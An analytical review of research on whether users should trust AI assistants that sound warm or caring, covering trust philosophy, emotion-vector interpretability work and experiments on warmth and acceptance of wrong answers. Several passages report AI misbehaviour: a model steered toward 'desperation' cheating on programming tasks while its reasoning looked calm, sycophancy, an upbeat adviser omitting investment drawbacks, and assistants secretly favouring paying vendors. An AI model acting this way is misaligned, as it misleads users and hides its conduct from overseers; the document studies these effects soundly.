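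Even if the error view is correct about concern and obligation, users can still be right about how an assistant is disposed to behave. Kant's neighbours were right to set their clocks by his habits. Similarly, if the alerts do arrive, an owner who expects them is predicting accurately. Paul Faulkner calls this attitude predictive trust. He considers it a genuine form of trust, but thinks only disappointment is warranted when it fails. He contrasts it with affective trust, in which a person expects someone to come through because they ought to.

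However, "disposition to help" needs spelling out. *The Code That Binds Us* points out that developers tend to train assistants on preferences that users reveal in the moment, for example through ratings, which are a remote proxy for what they would want on reflection. An assistant could therefore have a reliable disposition to leave the owner satisfied at the end of each session. The owner could easily mistake that for a disposition to protect the firm's finances, because the two produce the same behaviour until a reassuring answer turns out to be wrong.

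It is harder to say whether there might also be some truth in users' belief that an assistant is concerned for them. *The Code That Binds Us* allows that an assistant can simulate caring but denies that it can truly care, if caring involves a feeling. The denial assumes that there is nothing in the system to have the feeling, and the paper is explicitly agnostic on the wider debate about AI consciousness.

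*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, 1,200 per emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a "vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity they could look for elsewhere. They then tried twelve messages that implied different emotions, from a baby's first steps to an eviction notice, and all twelve activated the "loving" vector just before the model replied.

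The vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303.

These results are evidence that a sympathetic reply is more than surface wording. They are much weaker evidence of feeling, because the vectors represent the *concept* of an emotion and also respond to the emotions of characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply any subjective experience. They also found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity, although the model can look back over the conversation to work out what the emotion was. For the owner, this lack of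 persistence matters more than whether the model feels anything, because a concern that exists only while the model is producing text does not help with an invoice due on Friday.

A user also cannot read these states from an assistant's tone. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic argues that describing the model as "desperate" is useful because the word refers to a measurable pattern that affects behaviour. The summary also warns that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust. The researchers could use the word safely because they had measured the pattern, but the owner has only the wording of the reply.

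### Why good intent would not be enough

Even if the assistant really did want the loan to go through, the owner would have little reason to stop checking the columns. A devoted sister who is bad at arithmetic could still miss an error in a cash-flow table because she doesn't know how to look for it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* gives the example of a medical assistant whose developers trained it on a forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice might sound compelling but be unsafe, even though nobody involved wished the user harm.

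Good intent does rule out some errors, but a rough calculation shows that the effect is small. Suppose an assistant gets 5 tables in 100 wrong, one of them because the product favours someone else's interests, perhaps by leaving out a fee. Proof of good intent would remove that error and leave four. Under Peh and colleagues' rule for reviewers, with equal stakes, the factor by which evidence of an error must outweigh the evidence against one would then rise from 19 to 24. That justifies slightly less suspicion, but falls far short of justifying no checks at all.

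Even real concern for the user might bias an assistant's advice, just as a friend who can't bear to upset you may judge your business plan too kindly. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion representations influence how often the model is sycophantic, or tells users what they want to hear.

The company behind the assistant also has its own interests. In Baier's example, customers can rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep poison off the shelves, and they can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his profits. Developers have a similar reason to serve their users, since people abandon products that fail them. But their interests also diverge from users' interests in ways users may not be able to see. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* gives the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays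 to suit the user's tastes, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. A lender that supplied the owner's assistant might gain from every completed application, including one for a loan the firm could not afford.

A company can also withdraw what users rely on. *The Code That Binds Us* describes a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around a city. The person now depends on the assistant, but its developer may not have committed to keeping it running. Something similar happened in early 2023, when the company Luka removed features from its Replika companions and some users felt that they had lost their best friend. Users could not have learned from the companions' friendly manner how long the company would maintain them.

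### When trust becomes too much

An owner might stop watching for late payments because the alerts have arrived every time for two years and the company must pay compensation if one fails. That much trust may be entirely reasonable. But if the owner stops watching because the assistant sounded concerned, the same behaviour is overtrust.

Users can trust an assistant too much without being careless, or even believing that it cares about them. If the company's website wrongly states that the assistant monitors invoices, the owner's trust is reasonable given the evidence, but still greater than the product warrants.

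A mistaken belief that the assistant is committed does harm when it makes checking the assistant's work seem out of place. Baier calls trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work, then secretly follows the car to make sure. Between people, secretly checking like this seems to end the trust, although quieter precautions such as buying insurance do not. An owner who thinks of the assistant as a committed partner may feel that rechecking its sums is a little like following the car. If the assistant has no good will to doubt, the owner loses only time by checking.

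One way to identify excess trust is to consider what the owner would have done without the assistant's friendly sentence. If a scheduled task will check the payment, the owner learns about a real function from "I'll keep an eye on that payment" and should act differently without that sentence. No such function supports "We'll get this right together", so if the owner stopped adding up the columns because of it, they are trusting the assistant too much.

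## How perceived care affects trust

When an assistant says "We'll get this right together," the owner might think better of its intentions, its honesty or its arithmetic. Only a better opinion of its arithmetic would give the owner a direct reason to check fewer of its sums. Asking people only how much they trust an assistant mixes these opinions together.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

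The usual way of separating them comes from research on trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and they name three qualities that make someone seem worth trusting:

- Ability is skill in a particular area. Colleagues may trust an analyst's calculations without trusting the analyst to make first contact with an important customer.
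- Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words.
- Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. A mentor shows it by helping a junior colleague without having to and without any reward.

The mentor example shows what benevolence adds to ability and honesty. A mentor who has both but feels no attachment to an employee might learn of the employee's mistake and use that information to help the company at the employee's expense.

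Benevolence in this sense is an awkward fit for a commercial assistant, because the company that sells it expects a reward. Mayer and colleagues also warn that strict controls in an organisation can keep trust from developing, since people may attribute good behaviour to the controls. A user who knows that a company trained its assistant to sound kind could likewise discount the kindness as a product of the training.

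In their model, people act on trust when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. Whatever the assistant's tone, the owner might accept its wording of a cover letter, where the risk is low, but check the final loan total, where the risk is high. A small rise in trust would then change behaviour only for tasks in between, such as the monthly subtotals. The model has no units for trust or risk, so it cannot predict which tasks those are.

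A single trust score can hide which of a user's beliefs about an assistant changed. Suppose a questionnaire has five items about ability, three about integrity and three about benevolence, all on seven-point scales. If a friendly sentence raises each benevolence item by 0.6 points and changes nothing else, the average of all eleven rises by only 0.16, and a researcher might conclude that friendliness hardly matters. The average would rise by the same amount if each ability item went up by 0.36, although the user would then think better of the assistant's skill but not of its intentions.

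### People who find an assistant humanlike

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire with this mix of items but analysed the three qualities separately. The researchers had 270 Reddit users in the United States install a browser extension that showed an AI assistant next to a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant offered either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For about half the participants, it also had a panel explaining its output. Participants then rated how intelligent and humanlike the assistant seemed, and how far they agreed with statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind".

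On average, participants rated the assistant 5.40 out of 7 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. Mao and colleagues then estimated how perceived intelligence and anthropomorphism were each related to these ratings, controlling for the other.

| | Benevolence | Integrity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.34 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

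Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who scored one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism rated its benevolence about a third of a standard deviation higher. They did not reliably rate its ability or integrity higher. When Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method designed for rating scales, the difference in benevolence was 0.30 standard deviations, and the differences in ability and integrity were still not significant.

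This part of the study is correlational. Mao and colleagues randomly varied the number of functions and the presence of an explanation, but not how humanlike the assistant was, so the differences in anthropomorphism came from the participants. The only main effect of the randomised features that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was that participants thought an assistant with three functions had more functions.

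The link could therefore run in either direction. Someone who already thinks an assistant means well may come to see it as more like a person. The two scales may also overlap, because saying that an assistant has a user's interests "in mind" implies that it has a mind. A general tendency to give high ratings is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised the ability and integrity ratings too. However, adjusting for perceived intelligence may have removed much of that tendency's effect. Participants rated the assistant only 2.61 out of 7 for anthropomorphism on average, so the result is a poor guide to people who feel they know their assistant well.

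Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied how such beliefs affect people's perception of risk. Their 1,256 participants, most of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and rated how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The researchers measured cognitive trust, which concerns competence and credibility and is close to trust in ability. They also measured affective trust, which concerns warmth and goodwill and is close to benevolence trust but includes an emotional bond.

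Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.40 points more affective trust and 0.22 points more cognitive trust. Each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Through cognitive trust, each extra point of humanlikeness was therefore associated with about 0.07 points less perceived risk (0.22 × 0.32).

Despite that path, people who found the chatbot more humanlike thought its advice slightly riskier overall, by 0.08 points for each point of humanlikeness. Among people with equal cognitive trust, the increase was 0.15 points per point of humanlikeness. Affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and had no significant association with it in another. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust lowered perceived risk, but the results support this only for cognitive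 trust.

The pattern also differed with financial knowledge. For people who rated their own knowledge low, humanlikeness was linked to lower perceived risk through cognitive trust (−0.09 per point), with no significant link to higher perceived risk. For people who rated it high, the link through trust was weaker (−0.06), and a direct link to higher perceived risk (+0.16) outweighed it. If these links are causal, a humanlike adviser would reassure mainly the people least able to spot a bad recommendation.

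That conclusion warrants caution. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the measure may partly reflect confidence, and the full regression explained only 7% of the variation in perceived risk. The risk question also asked about following the chatbot's advice, so the answers partly reflect what people thought of the chatbot. Mayer and colleagues separate perceived risk from opinions of the trusted party by counting only dangers that have nothing to do with that party.

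### Making an assistant more humanlike

Unlike Mao and colleagues, Reani and colleagues randomly varied how humanlike their chatbot was. It had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, went by "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly style with small talk or in a procedural one. The friendly style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points out of 7, the photo by 0.20, and the human name by 0.01. None of these features, alone or in combination, significantly changed either kind of trust.

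Reani and colleagues suggest that design affects trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more humanlike. That is possible, but the effect would be very small. Even if each one-point increase in perceived humanlikeness caused the full 0.40-point rise in affective trust, the friendly style would raise trust by only about 0.12 points. By a rough calculation, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small. Its null result is good evidence that these cues don't have a large effect, but they could still have a small one.

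Other researchers have found that a name has a much bigger effect. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first, 301 people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer and a riskier fund. They then received advice to switch to the other fund, and were more willing to switch if the advice came from their partner than if it came from an AI adviser. Both kinds of trust helped explain the difference, but affective trust, which includes the feeling that the adviser cared, was a much stronger predictor.

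In the second experiment, with 298 people, participants advised by an AI called "Alex" were as likely to accept the advice as those advised by their partner, and more likely than those advised by a nameless AI. Affective trust again accounted for most of the effect. In two further experiments, with 445 and 376 people, a partner who had used AI to prepare the advice was as persuasive as a partner who had not, and both were more persuasive than AI alone. The last experiment used real investment funds.

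A name made a large difference in one study and almost none in another. One possible reason is that Hermann and Alberhasky's participants only read a scenario, so the name was one of the few things they knew about the adviser, while Reani and colleagues' participants talked with theirs and had more information about it. Also, with about 100 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between "Alex" and a partner does not show that people trusted them equally.

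The comparison with a partner has another weakness as a test of perceived care. People may follow a partner's advice because they want to avoid an argument or because the partner will share the money. Since the inheritance was imaginary, following the advice also put no real money at risk.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put real money at stake. In their second study, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil talked to one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers varied two groups of features:

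- Design: the humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral style.
- Sociability: the sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

People who used the version with both sets of humanlike features rated it 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who used the version with neither. They also sent more messages, by 0.25 standard deviations, but did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent.

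Each participant then played a trust game with the chatbot. The participant received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 60 points kept 40, and the chatbot received 180. The participant then ended with 130 points if the chatbot returned half and 40 if it returned nothing. The researchers measured trust by the number of points sent.

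Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A study can also find no difference because it is too small to detect one, so the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. They chose 0.20 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, and the test ruled out effects at least that large in every comparison. Given the size of the groups, an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations is still possible. A separate Bayesian analysis also favoured no difference, by factors of 12 to 35.

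This is the strongest evidence that humanlike design can leave trust unchanged, but the game was closer to a test of trust in the chatbot's benevolence than in its ability, since returning the points took no skill, only a willingness to share. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, so the result shows that a friendly manner did not make people ignore a stated selfish motive. It is weaker evidence about someone like the owner, who has no such warning and has to guess the assistant's motives from its manner.

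The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because self-reported trust did not rise overall either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlikeness increases trust only when people also think the chatbot is competent and shares their goals, and their design did not change those opinions. Mao and colleagues similarly found no reliable link between anthropomorphism and perceived ability.

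The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the more humanlike chatbots raised self-reported trust and made participants more likely to say that they would use the chatbot again and that it would make a good friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but without the sociable conversation lowered all three measures. The researchers speculate that Japanese users may be more alert to inauthenticity because they are familiar with humanlike machines.

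That explanation is premature, because each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects of about 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers also estimated the effects of three humanlike versions on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 estimates would look significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and the contrast between Brazil and Japan needs a larger study before anyone designs a product around it.

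Participants also chatted for only about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food, and the researchers measured their reactions straight afterwards. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that people might respond differently when they want medical or financial advice, or emotional support in a crisis. A loan application is closer to those cases than to a chat about food.

### Trust after mistakes

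*Almost human* (de Visser et al., 2016), which predates the current generation of chatbots, tested how people's trust changed as advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable. Across three experiments, people lost trust in the humanlike agents more slowly, an effect the paper calls trust resilience. The difference was greater when people were more uncertain.

Trust resilience helps when an assistant makes one unusual mistake, because a user who keeps trusting it avoids rejecting a lot of good work, but it does harm if the assistant's work has become worse, because the same user will accept more errors. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice kept getting worse, so trust that fell slowly was likely to become overtrust.

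The researchers also gave the agents humanlike ways of repairing trust, and this largely removed the differences between them. Chat assistants already apologise readily when a user points out an error. If these apologies work the same way, making an assistant look or sound more human might do little more to make trust resilient.

Later evidence for the effect is weaker. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) replicated the study with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word they guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust, and gave a final answer. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust fell differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.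 The sample was small, and a vocabulary lesson may involve less uncertainty than the original tasks, so the replication weakens the 2016 finding but does not overturn it.

Neither experiment tested a language model in open conversation, and the results may not apply there. The experimenters controlled how often the agents were right, and participants could learn from repeated feedback. But the owner of the firm may not learn of a wrong total until the bank rejects the application. Trust could then remain high because the owner has not noticed any mistakes, whether or not the assistant seems human. Mao and colleagues (2026) still leave it to future research to establish whether humanlike cues affect confidence in an assistant's performance or the sense that it acts in the user's interests.

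### What reconciles the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from mixing comparisons between people with comparisons between designs. Mao and colleagues, and Reani and colleagues in their analysis of perceived risk, compared people who found the same sort of assistant more or less humanlike. People differ a great deal in this, and in the financial experiment the eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness. Humanlikeness and trust can therefore be strongly linked across people even if any particular design has a very weak effect. Some people may be inclined both to see an assistant as humanlike and to think well of it.

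The effect of adding warmth or humanlike cues also depends on how personable the assistant already is. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that GPT-4o has strong social capabilities by default, so even their least humanlike chatbot may have been fairly personable. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, extra warmth made a significant difference to trust only when the chatbot had been very cold. Hermann and Alberhasky's nameless adviser had very little personality, which may be why giving it a name had such a large effect.

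The stakes may also determine whether feeling cared for affects what people do. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026) found that supportive language raised affective trust, but that affective trust predicted whether people followed the advice only when the risk was low. Cognitive trust was the strongest predictor at both levels of risk. This fits Mayer and colleagues' model, in which a small gain in trust changes behaviour only if the perceived risk is not too high.

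Hermann and Alberhasky's results seem to contradict this, because affective trust mattered most in their experiments even when people had $10,000 to invest. But the money was imaginary, and the comparison was between a romantic partner and a piece of software. Those two differ far more in perceived care than a supportive and a neutral chatbot do, so perceived care could explain more of people's choices.

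On this evidence, the owner who reads "We'll get this right together" is more likely to conclude that the assistant means well than that it is good at arithmetic. Believing that it means well could affect whether the owner checks a minor figure, but would probably have less effect on whether they check one that could get the application rejected. An owner who knows little about finance may be an exception, because for them a humanlike manner may also be associated with greater confidence in the assistant's competence.

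Perceived care might affect trust more over time. Mayer and colleagues expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, because people need repeated dealings with someone to judge whether that person wishes them well. The recent chatbot experiments measured trust after a single short encounter. Someone who has used the same assistant for months has far more to judge it by, though much of that may just be friendly language.

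## How warmth affects the acceptance of wrong answers

To test whether an assistant's warmth does harm, researchers have to give some people a warm assistant and others a neutral one, make both give wrong answers, and count how often each group accepts them. Higher trust in the warm assistant does not by itself prove that warmth does harm.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied whether 199 people checked a chatbot's answers to six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers it displayed to each participant were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' own accounts of whether they had checked.

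The researchers generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, which kept the facts the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

Most of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot's answer was French Guiana, a French territory that has more forest per person than any country. A hurried web search could therefore seem to confirm the mistake.

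The table gives the effect of warmth as odds ratios, calculated from the published coefficients. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means warmth made no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm compared with neutral | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | .030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | .057 |
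| Agreeing with any answer | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | .077 |
| Choosing the correct option, all questions | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | .225 |
| Visiting an ordinary (non-AI) website | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 | .502 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. For a participant who was average in other respects, that raises the chance from about 35% to about 53%. The increase across the whole group would be somewhat smaller, because some participants accepted almost every wrong answer and others almost none.

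Participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often, but the drop in their accuracy on those questions was small enough to be chance (an odds ratio of 0.75). The format may be part of the reason, because every question had two other wrong options. Switching from one of those to the chatbot's wrong answer increased agreement without adding a mistake.

Warmth made no detectable difference to checking either, though the interval for website visits is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit them.

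### How much six questions can show

Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth indirect, because it changed participants' agreement with the chatbot without measurably changing how much they checked or their overall accuracy. They suggest that when the chatbot was wrong, participants found conflicting information elsewhere, could not tell which source was right, and were nudged towards the chatbot by its warm tone without noticing. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them treated it as a reason not to.

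The experiment did not test this explanation, and the results fit it poorly. Sources should have clashed less often when the chatbot was right, even on questions as confusing as these. Yet the odds ratios for right and wrong answers are almost the same. One p-value is just below the usual .05 threshold and the other just above it, but that doesn't show that the effects differ. A simpler reading is that warmth made people a little more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them, and no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

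Even that is uncertain. The researchers' hypothesis concerned agreement with the chatbot in general, for which the p-value was .077. Of the eight main analyses of warmth's effect, only the one for wrong answers passed the threshold for statistical significance. If warmth had no effect and the analyses were independent, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time. The analyses overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide.

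The statistical model adjusts for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, a rating they gave after seeing its answer. If the warm tone made the chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment could distort the estimated effect of warmth.

The participants gave 597 responses to wrong answers, but the experiment included only six wrong answers, and this limits the evidence more than the number of participants does. The statistical model allows the level of agreement to vary between questions, but not the effect of warmth. If the warm tone increased agreement mainly on the forest question, the model would still show a general effect, with too small a margin of error. The result is weak evidence that warmth increases agreement, and very weak evidence that it does so only when the assistant is wrong, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with many more questions.

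If warmth increases agreement with right and wrong answers alike, the harm depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose an assistant gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If the estimates are accurate, the warm version would lead a typical user to accept about ten more of the right answers and one more of the wrong ones. The user's average accuracy could well improve. But someone preparing a loan application may lose the loan by accepting a wrong total, which is much worse than spending a few minutes rechecking a right one.

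### An assistant that argued against experts

The same group tested warmth again in a task with no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts had recommended the budget to cover the project's risks, but it would leave less money for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

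The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For half the participants it was warm, praising their questions and adding emojis. For half it also tailored its explanations with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
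| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailored explanations was the most persuasive, although the difference between it and the assistant with both could easily be due to chance. When the explanations were not tailored, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points, after adjustment for differences between participants. When they were tailored, warmth increased the fall by 4.0 points, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

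Warmth made no detectable difference to decisions. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, 57% of the initial approvers switched to rejection with both the neutral and the warm assistant. By a rough calculation, these numbers are compatible with a true difference of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect on decisions, but there could still be a smaller one that is big enough to worry about.

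The budget was fictional and neither side was right about it, so none of these switches shows someone accepting a wrong answer. They do show that an assistant needs little friendliness to be persuasive. More than half the people who had sided with the experts changed their minds after a short chat, whatever the assistant's tone. Some might have done so on reflection anyway, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without an assistant. But only 11 of the 116 people who had initially rejected the budget moved the other way, so the assistant's arguments probably account for most of the switching.

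Yazan and colleagues offer several reasons why warmth might have backfired. The neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. Emojis may look unprofessional in a formal setting, and praise may reveal an attempt to persuade. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth on its own was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for readability. Because the warm tone itself changed the readability, this adjustment cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of readability.

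The trust ratings weakly support the explanation based on competence. People who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. But when that kind of trust was held equal, those who felt secure and comfortable relying on the assistant lost less confidence in the experts. Participants gave these ratings after deciding, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the assistant to fit the decision. Warmth did not significantly change either kind of trust.

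### When a persona changes the advice

More alarmingly, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that people preferred a cheerful adviser that guided them less well. Thirty-one people each played two investors described in short narratives, with a different adviser each time. One adviser had an extroverted, agreeable and open persona, while the other was conscientious, reserved and more anxious. Both ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

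Participants discussed four companies with each adviser, then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest. The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. The correlation averaged 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one.

That gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the advisers, because a ranking of four companies is a very coarse measure and there were only about thirty rankings for each adviser. By a rough calculation, two equally good advisers could easily differ by 0.14 through luck.

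The finding on trust is also narrower than the paper's abstract implies. Across all participants, emotional trust averaged 5.15 out of 7 for the extroverted adviser and 5.04 for the conscientious one, which is not a reliable difference. Trust in the extroverted adviser was significantly higher (5.24 against 4.71) only among participants whose investment preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well, a group of just 17 people, judging from the averages. The clearest result was that participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.89).

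The advice itself is more informative than either number. The extroverted adviser used more positive language, emphasized the attractions of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. If participants did choose worse with the extroverted adviser, the reason may be the information it left out rather than its tone. The experiment is therefore a poor test of warmth alone, but it illustrates a realistic risk for products. A company that instructs an assistant to be upbeat may unintentionally cause it to leave out bad news.

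### Emojis, concern and partnership

So far, "warmth" has meant either praise with emojis or a whole personality. Neither closely resembles a claim of shared effort, such as "We'll get this right together". *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, comes closest to testing this kind of warmth, which it compared directly with expressed concern.

The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100. In one, they judged how far a junior accountant should go towards reporting a mentor who was misstating expenses. A chatbot then argued for a position about 15 to 20 points from their own, and they judged again. The chatbot wrote with care and empathy to one group, used "we" and "us" with another, as though they were thinking the problem through together, and was formal and impersonal with the rest.

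Oleksa measured how far people moved toward the chatbot's position as a fraction of their initial distance from it. Someone who started at 40, received advice of 60 and ended at 45 would score 0.25. The averages were 0.26 with the caring chatbot, 0.14 with the "we" chatbot and 0.19 with the formal one, but the differences were not significant.

This result deserves little weight, mainly because participants did not perceive the chatbots' differences in style. They rated the caring chatbot no warmer than the formal one. They also felt no more "in it together" with the chatbot that used "we" 377 times than with the formal one, which used it once. The thesis therefore gives no reason to think that using "we" often makes people more compliant, but it can't show what happens when users do feel they have a partner.

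| Experiment | What made the assistant friendly | Did people notice? | Effect on what they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Praise, emojis, an offer to explore further | Yes | More agreement with wrong answers, and perhaps with right ones |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise and emojis | Yes | No detectable change in decisions |
| Takayanagi and colleagues, investments | An extroverted personality that played down drawbacks | 7 of 31 remarked on it | Worse rankings, but within the range of chance |
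| Oleksa, expressed care | Empathy and personal address | No | No significant change |
| Oleksa, partnership | "We" and "us" | No | No significant change |

Praise, expressed concern and claims of partnership are different treatments. There is no reason to expect them to have the same effect, and an average across them would not describe any real product. Praise is about the user and takes the assistant no effort to give. Expressed concern implies that the outcome matters to the assistant. A claim of partnership implies that the assistant is doing part of the work, and only this message would give a user a reason to do less of it.

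Other studies suggest effects of social manner that don't fit neatly into these categories. *Rel-A.I* (2024) reports that a model's warmth, including whether it opens with a greeting, can change how far people rely on the same expression of certainty. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 58.7% of the incorrect advice they received in fairly clear-cut cases, but 90% of the incorrect advice from a version called ASHA-Friend-Bot. They accepted that version's correct advice at nearly the same rate, so they barely distinguished correct advice from incorrect. However, the experimenters varied appeals to social norms, so a friendly tone may not explain the result.

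No published experiment appears to have directly varied how much commitment an assistant expresses and counted the errors people caught. Researchers could give everyone the same cash-flow table with planted mistakes. One group would read a neutral note, another praise, and a third "I'll go through the totals again before you submit." The researchers would count the mistakes each group found, the correct figures it wrongly changed and the columns it checked. They would also need a version in which the assistant actually rechecks the totals, since people who check less in that case may be acting sensibly.

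### Why warmth might make errors easier to accept

Warmth may lead people to accept wrong answers by making them less suspicious. They should then check less, and the browser logs showed no sign of that, though a drop in checking could have gone undetected. Praise can also make people more suspicious, as it did in the 2010 flattery experiment when participants had no second task to distract them. Participants in the flood experiment also had only one task, which may be why praise did not make the assistant more persuasive.

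People may also be reluctant to contradict an assistant that has been kind to them. This is plausible in a chat, where a user might have to type "that total is wrong" to an assistant that has just complimented their bookkeeping. It is less likely to explain the result with factual questions, because participants chose their answers from a list on the survey page and the chatbot could not react. Oleksa's participants also had longer conversations with the caring chatbot, typically three turns instead of one, but did not move significantly further towards its position.

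Yazan and colleagues' own explanation is that warmth acts as a tiebreaker when people are unsure. Suppose a user sees 100 wrong answers, firmly accepts 30, firmly rejects 40, and is unsure about the other 30, accepting half of them. If a warm tone led the user to accept 70% of the doubtful answers instead, the total accepted would rise from 45 to 51. Warmth would have a modest effect overall and none on answers the user was already certain about.

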